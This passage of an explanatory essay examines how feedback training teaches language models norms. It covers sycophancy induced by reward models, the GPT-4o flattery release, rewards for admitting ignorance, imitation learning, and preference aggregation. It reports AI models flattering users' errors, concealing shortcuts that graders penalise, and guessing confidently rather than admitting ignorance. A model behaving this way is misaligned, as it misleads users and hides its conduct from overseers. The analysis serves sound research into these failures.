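To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

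They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and more truthful on the others. The same feedback can therefore teach honesty on most questions and flattery on a large minority. Overall, a model agreed with users' errors more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

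#### Why raters favour agreement

Raters may favor agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias toward agreement should be strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. The GPT-4o update is consistent with the conjecture, because users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down were judging replies to their own messages, while most InstructGPT raters were judging replies to other people's.

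*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the problem is the question "which response is better?" A rater has to reduce many considerations to one choice, and agreement with the user still influences that choice because it is easy to see. On this view, collecting more comparisons of the same kind can't help.

The mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues supports part of this argument, because the bias remains even with unlimited comparisons. But in their experiment the reward favoured correction on most questions, which is evidence against the idea that comparisons always teach sycophancy. With different raters or better-informed choices, the reward might favour correction on more questions.

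### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example with a lead of 0.2, a penalty of 0.2 would keep agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that a penalty of the right size makes the smallest change to the trained model that prevents sycophancy from increasing. They did not train a model with it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best-scoring of several answers.

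The penalty for agreement only stops sycophancy from increasing, so a model that was sycophantic before the feedback stays that way. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when an answer flatters through tone or by leaving things out. A model trained to avoid the penalty may learn to agree in ways the program misses.

Penalties can teach concealment in the same way, because they apply only to misconduct the grader can see. If a grader penalises only the shortcuts a model admits to, the model can raise its score by not mentioning them.

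Another remedy is to rely less on what people like. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight. But an AI rater trained on human preferences can still inherit the bias, and the reward models in their experiment were raters of this kind.

Checkable rewards avoid the bias on tasks with a correct answer, and they can limit the damage from rewarding popularity. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama only on a reward model's scores for chat, its accuracy on maths problems fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. A version trained on both chat and checkable maths reached 57.3%, and its chat answers were also slightly better. Checkable rewards therefore protect skills that a program can test, but they help less when a user wants praise for a bad poem.

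OpenAI's remedies mostly changed how it decides what to release. Its usual tests of GPT-4o had looked good, and a small group of users liked the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and block a release over behaviour problems, even when users' ratings are good. It also announced changes to its training methods and to ChatGPT's standing instructions to steer the model away from flattery. Testing before release can catch a sycophantic model, but the next model will have the same tendency unless the reward changes.

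## Which norms require feedback on the model's own behaviour

Feedback can teach a model to flatter as well as to be honest, so developers need to know which norms a model can learn without feedback. Whether a norm requires feedback depends on what a learner has to know to follow it. Suppose a town library uses a language model to answer its email.

| Norm | What the model must know to follow it |
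|---|---|
| Don't mock a reader who spells badly | What people generally find insulting |
| Charge no fines to under-18s, as the library decided last Monday | A decision that no training text records |
| Say so when you don't know the answer | How reliable the model's own answer is |
| If you gave a reader the wrong closing time, put it right | What to do in a situation the model itself created |
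| Turn down a local author's novel honestly but kindly | How much honesty and kindness matter here, and to this author |

### Norms that people often write about

Language models learn the content of norms that people discuss often from text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a study of the plausible falsehoods that models produce, gives a statistical reason to expect this. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts mention it. A birthday that appears in only one obituary is much harder to get right, because nothing else in the text helps a model work it out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

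Most norms, like the one about the phone at the funeral, are easier to learn than birthdays because they follow a pattern. A joke about a reader's spelling, for example, resembles many other insults in the training text. An arbitrary local custom, such as which evening a street puts out its rubbish, is more like the birthday in the obituary because it doesn't follow a pattern.

Text also contains common errors and prejudices, so developers still have to train a model further towards the norms they want. Knowing a norm also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, as the case of Dana and the false waiting time showed. But the further training doesn't have to come from people reacting to the model's answers. Google's Gemini models behaved much the same in ethical dilemmas when they had learned only from example answers. If developers want to use rewards, another model that has learned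 the same norm from text can grade the answers.

### Local and new rules

A model can't learn from older text, or from practice, that the library abolished fines for under-18s last Monday. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a model can't create new information about what people want by producing more answers of its own. If the reward model was trained on judgments made before Monday, its scores will reflect the old policy.

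A sentence in the model's instructions conveys the rule immediately. Reactions could also convey it, but more slowly. If the library might have chosen any of 1,000 policies, a yes-or-no reaction can at best rule out half of those that remain, so the model would need about ten perfectly chosen attempts to find the right one. Developers can also put a rule into training documents or examples, although the charter experiment showed that a few contrary examples can easily undo this.

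Someone who knows about the decision therefore has to supply it, but nobody has to watch the model at work. Once the rule is in writing, a program can check whether a reply asks a fifteen-year-old for money. Customs that staff recognise but can't put into words, such as how familiar to be with regular visitors, are harder. Staff would have to teach these through examples or reactions.

### Admitting ignorance

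Suppose the library's staff write example answers to 100 questions from readers. They answer the 80 they know and write "I don't know" for the other 20. Before training, the model can correctly answer only 60 of those 80. Training it to imitate these honest answers will therefore teach it to reply confidently to 20 questions it can't answer. It may memorise those 20 answers, but it will also learn to reply confidently to similar questions, even when it can't answer them correctly.

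To prevent this, the staff would have to find out which questions this particular model can't answer, and a different model would need different examples. A scoring rule avoids the problem because the right response under the rule depends on what the model itself knows. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose *c* points and "I don't know" earn 0. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is:

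p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p > c/(1 + c). With *c* at 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With *c* at 3, the threshold is 75%, and with *c* at 9 it is 90%.

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer, at 0, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". Suppose the model guesses on the 20 questions and gets two right. It scores 62 points, compared with 60 for admitting ignorance. If *c* is 3, the 18 wrong guesses lose it 54 points, so guessing scores 8 and admitting ignorance still scores 60.

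Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but possibly less than it gave some answers containing falsehoods. The researchers propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold and a matching penalty.

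#### Why instructions are not enough

Models have some information about their own reliability before anyone trains them to use it. In an OpenAI comparison reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions after pretraining closely matched how often they were correct. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o declined to answer more often when it was less confident, and about half the time when its confidence was 77%.

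Instructions alone have often failed to make models admit when they don't know something. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested leading models with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At the highest penalty, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

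In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to train a model to admit ignorance. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one collection of factual questions and tested it on four. They instructed every version to answer "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows the average results when the model had no web pages to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
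| No extra training | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Imitating correct answers | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Imitating correct answers, or "I don't know" where the model had always failed | 20% | 34% | 47% |
| The same, but imitating the model's own reasoning | 32% | 57% | 12% |
| Reward of +1 for right answers, −1 for anything else | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Reward of +1 for right answers, 0 for "I don't know", −1 for wrong answers | 31% | 21% | 49% |

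Imitating correct answers made the model guess more often instead of declining, as in the library example. The researchers then tailored the training examples to the model. They had it attempt each question 256 times and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if every attempt failed. The resulting model declined about as often as the one trained with the three-way reward, but answered far fewer questions correctly. The three-way reward was therefore better at teaching the model when to decline.

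Part of the difference may come from damage to the model's reasoning, which training on bare answers seems to have caused. The version trained to imitate correct answers solved 16% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 83% before training. Training the model to imitate its own reasoning avoided most of this damage but hardly taught it to decline.

A fixed record of what the model doesn't know also becomes less useful as the model changes during training. Wei and colleagues tested this with web pages available to the model. It gave wrong answers 51% of the time after training on fixed pairs of better and worse responses, compared with 19% after training with three-way rewards for newly generated answers. Renewing the pairs between rounds reduced the rate to 32% by the third round, but it rose to 43% in the fourth.

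#### One model, many thresholds

A doctor's assistant should be more cautious than a quiz partner, so a single model would ideally adjust to the threshold the user sets. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier attempt that stated both the threshold and the penalty in each maths problem, but the model's rate of false answers hardly changed with the threshold.

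*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to the training algorithm. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the spread of the group's scores. If a group contains one "I don't know", scoring 0, and one wrong answer, scoring −c, subtraction gives c/2 and −c/2. The spread is c/2, so division gives 1 and −1 whatever the penalty was. Most groups contained only one or two different scores, so the training signal carried almost no information about the size of the penalty.

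The researchers removed the division and scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, so that very large penalties would not dominate training. When the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to about 81%. The model had learned to adjust its caution, but it was still overconfident at the highest threshold.

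#### Who has to do the grading

This norm needs feedback that depends on the model's own answers, but no person has to react to each one. Wei and colleagues used an AI judge that compared the answers with reference answers. When they used a rule-based checker instead, the model declined nearly every question. It got fewer than 4% wrong but almost none right, presumably because the checker marked correct answers as wrong if their wording differed from the reference.

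A good judge may not prevent this kind of collapse. *KARL* (2026) warns that a fixed three-way reward can push a model into always declining to answer. All its responses then get the same score, so learning stops.

Automatic grading also needs questions whose answers someone already knows. But it can extend to some other norms about the model's own state. For example, if an assistant claims to have tested a program, a grader can check the claim against a log of the assistant's actions.

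### Recovering from one's own mistakes

Example answers by competent staff seldom show what to do after a mistake, such as telling a reader the wrong closing time, because competent staff seldom make them. A learner that imitates these answers may have little guidance once it has made a mistake. Robotics researchers have long studied this problem. For example, if a car that learned by imitating a human driver drifts slightly towards the kerb, it soon faces a view that the driver never saw.

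*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) builds on an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell about how such errors compound. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε in situations that the expert reaches. Over a task of T steps, it has roughly a Tε chance of going wrong, and one early mistake can lead to mistakes on up to T steps. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is 100 mistakes, one at every step. If the learner could always recover at once, the expected number would be only Tε, or 1.

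The figure of 100 is an upper limit. For example, a learner might have to alternate left and right by looking at its own last move. After one slip, it keeps alternating out of step until a second slip happens to correct it. A formula from Ross and colleagues for a problem of this form gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, still far more than 1.

#### Corrections where the learner went wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, which works in four steps:

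1. The learner imitates a set of expert demonstrations.
2. It attempts the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each situation it reached with what the expert would have done there.
4. The learner trains on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

The expert's labels are contingent feedback, and like a parent's "he ran", they show the learner what to do instead. They reduce the limit from T²ε to uTε, where *u* is the most harm a single mistake can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. *u* is small if the expert can soon repair any mistake, but it can be as large as T if one mistake ruins the rest of the task, which brings the limit back to T²ε.

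The basic method, DAgger, cannot mark some mistakes as worse than others. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of driving near the edge of a cliff, where DAgger counts every departure from the expert's driving equally. The paper describes methods that also account for a mistake's later consequences. Children can get similar information from how firmly a parent insists.

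#### When passive imitation avoids the problem

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a learner can sometimes avoid compounding errors without any interaction. It has to train with the logarithmic penalty that language models use in pretraining, and be capable of representing the expert's behaviour exactly. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's expected shortfall is then at most:

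8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the most a whole task can be worth, n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of strategies the learner can choose between, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the task doesn't appear separately, but it can affect R if every step is worth something, or |Π| if the learner needs a separate strategy for each step. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, uses the same parameters at every step.

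The proof considers whole tasks instead of single steps. If a learner departs from the expert in 1% of tasks, and each departure ruins all 100 steps, the expected loss is one step per task. If those departures are isolated slips, the error rate is about one step in 10,000, and the earlier theorem's bound, T²ε, is also 1. The earlier theorem still holds, but with this kind of training the error rate per step can fall as tasks get longer.

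Longer tasks made the imitator noticeably worse at closing brackets in the right order, but not in experiments with a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. Foster and colleagues attribute the decline to the more complex strategy that longer bracket sequences require.

Their conditions are unlikely to hold fully for an assistant. If the staff know things the model doesn't, the model can't represent their behaviour exactly, which is the same obstacle as in the 100 questions. Human writers also vary in their responses to the same situation. Foster and colleagues found that a learner needs more demonstrations when the expert's behaviour varies, but interaction does not generally remove this difficulty.

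They also describe cases in which interaction does help, such as when an expert's first move is hard to copy but a mistake is easy to repair. Many everyday norms are like this. For example, a model may have difficulty learning every branch's holiday opening hours but can easily learn to write "Sorry, I gave you the wrong time."

Swamy and colleagues doubt that the argument about recovery applies directly to language models, because a model that can't backtrack has no way to take back a word. The objection is weaker for a model that can write a correction or an agent that can restore a file it deleted. Such models can also learn a good deal about recovery by reading, since many texts describe people apologising and making amends.

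The expert can be a person or a program. Ross and colleagues used a person to teach one learner to steer in a racing game, and a planning program to teach another to play *Super Mario Bros.* In the library, a program could check a corrected closing time against the published hours. It is harder to judge whether an apology will satisfy an offended reader, and a model that has learned about apologies from text could probably do so only in ordinary cases.

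### Weighing one norm against another

A model that turns down a bad novel has to find words that are both honest and kind. Most people could say which of two rejection letters manages this better, but would struggle to write a good one. Swamy and colleagues think this gap between judging and writing explains much of the value of interactive training.

DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons, without practice against a reward model. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, training with or without this practice gives the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent the same range of preferences. Yet when they trained models to summarise online posts, using the same human comparisons and the same algorithm, practice against a reward model clearly worked better.

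One proposed explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a learner needs fewer comparisons to learn it. The reward model then narrows the language model's search to ways of writing that score well under a fairly simple standard. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best summary almost as well as a reward model of the same size as the language model.

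The explanation also predicts that practice should stop helping when judging is as hard as doing. The researchers tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, writing is hardly harder than judging. Practice improved the share of comparisons won by only about one percentage point.
- **A score for matching a reference.** This score counted how many words a summary shared, in order, with one that a person had written. A judge would need to know the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. Practice brought no improvement.

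Tang and colleagues attributed the value of fresh answers to how well they match the learner's current tendencies. The two-word summaries were just as fresh but brought almost no benefit, so matching those tendencies is apparently not enough.

Swamy and colleagues' result suggests that practice helps more with some conflicts between norms than with others, though they did not study norms. If the only choice is whether to report an accident or hide it, anyone who can judge the options already knows what to do, so practice should add little to a good explanation. Practice should help more when the model has to write a letter or plan a week's work that satisfies several norms at once. Even then, feedback may be more a shortcut than a necessity, because their explanation of the result implies that its advantage would disappear with unlimited comparisons.

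#### Whose judgment counts

An automatic judge can weigh norms against each other when most people agree on the balance, but raters often disagree about it. For example, three raters might rank a blunt, a gentle and a funny rejection letter in different orders.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Blunt | Gentle | Funny |
| Ben | Gentle | Funny | Blunt |
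| Cleo | Funny | Blunt | Gentle |

Two of the three prefer the blunt letter to the gentle one, two prefer the gentle letter to the funny one, and two prefer the funny letter to the blunt one. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because blunt would have to score higher than gentle, gentle higher than funny, and funny higher than blunt. Swamy and colleagues note that pooled preferences often form a cycle like this, and suggest research on judges that compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one.

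Even a perfect summary of the three raters would not show what the local author wants. That information has to come from the author, just as the library's decision about fines has to come from someone who knows it. A request such as "Please tell me what's wrong with it" may be a better guide than the author's rating of the reply, since someone who asks for criticism may still rate praise higher.
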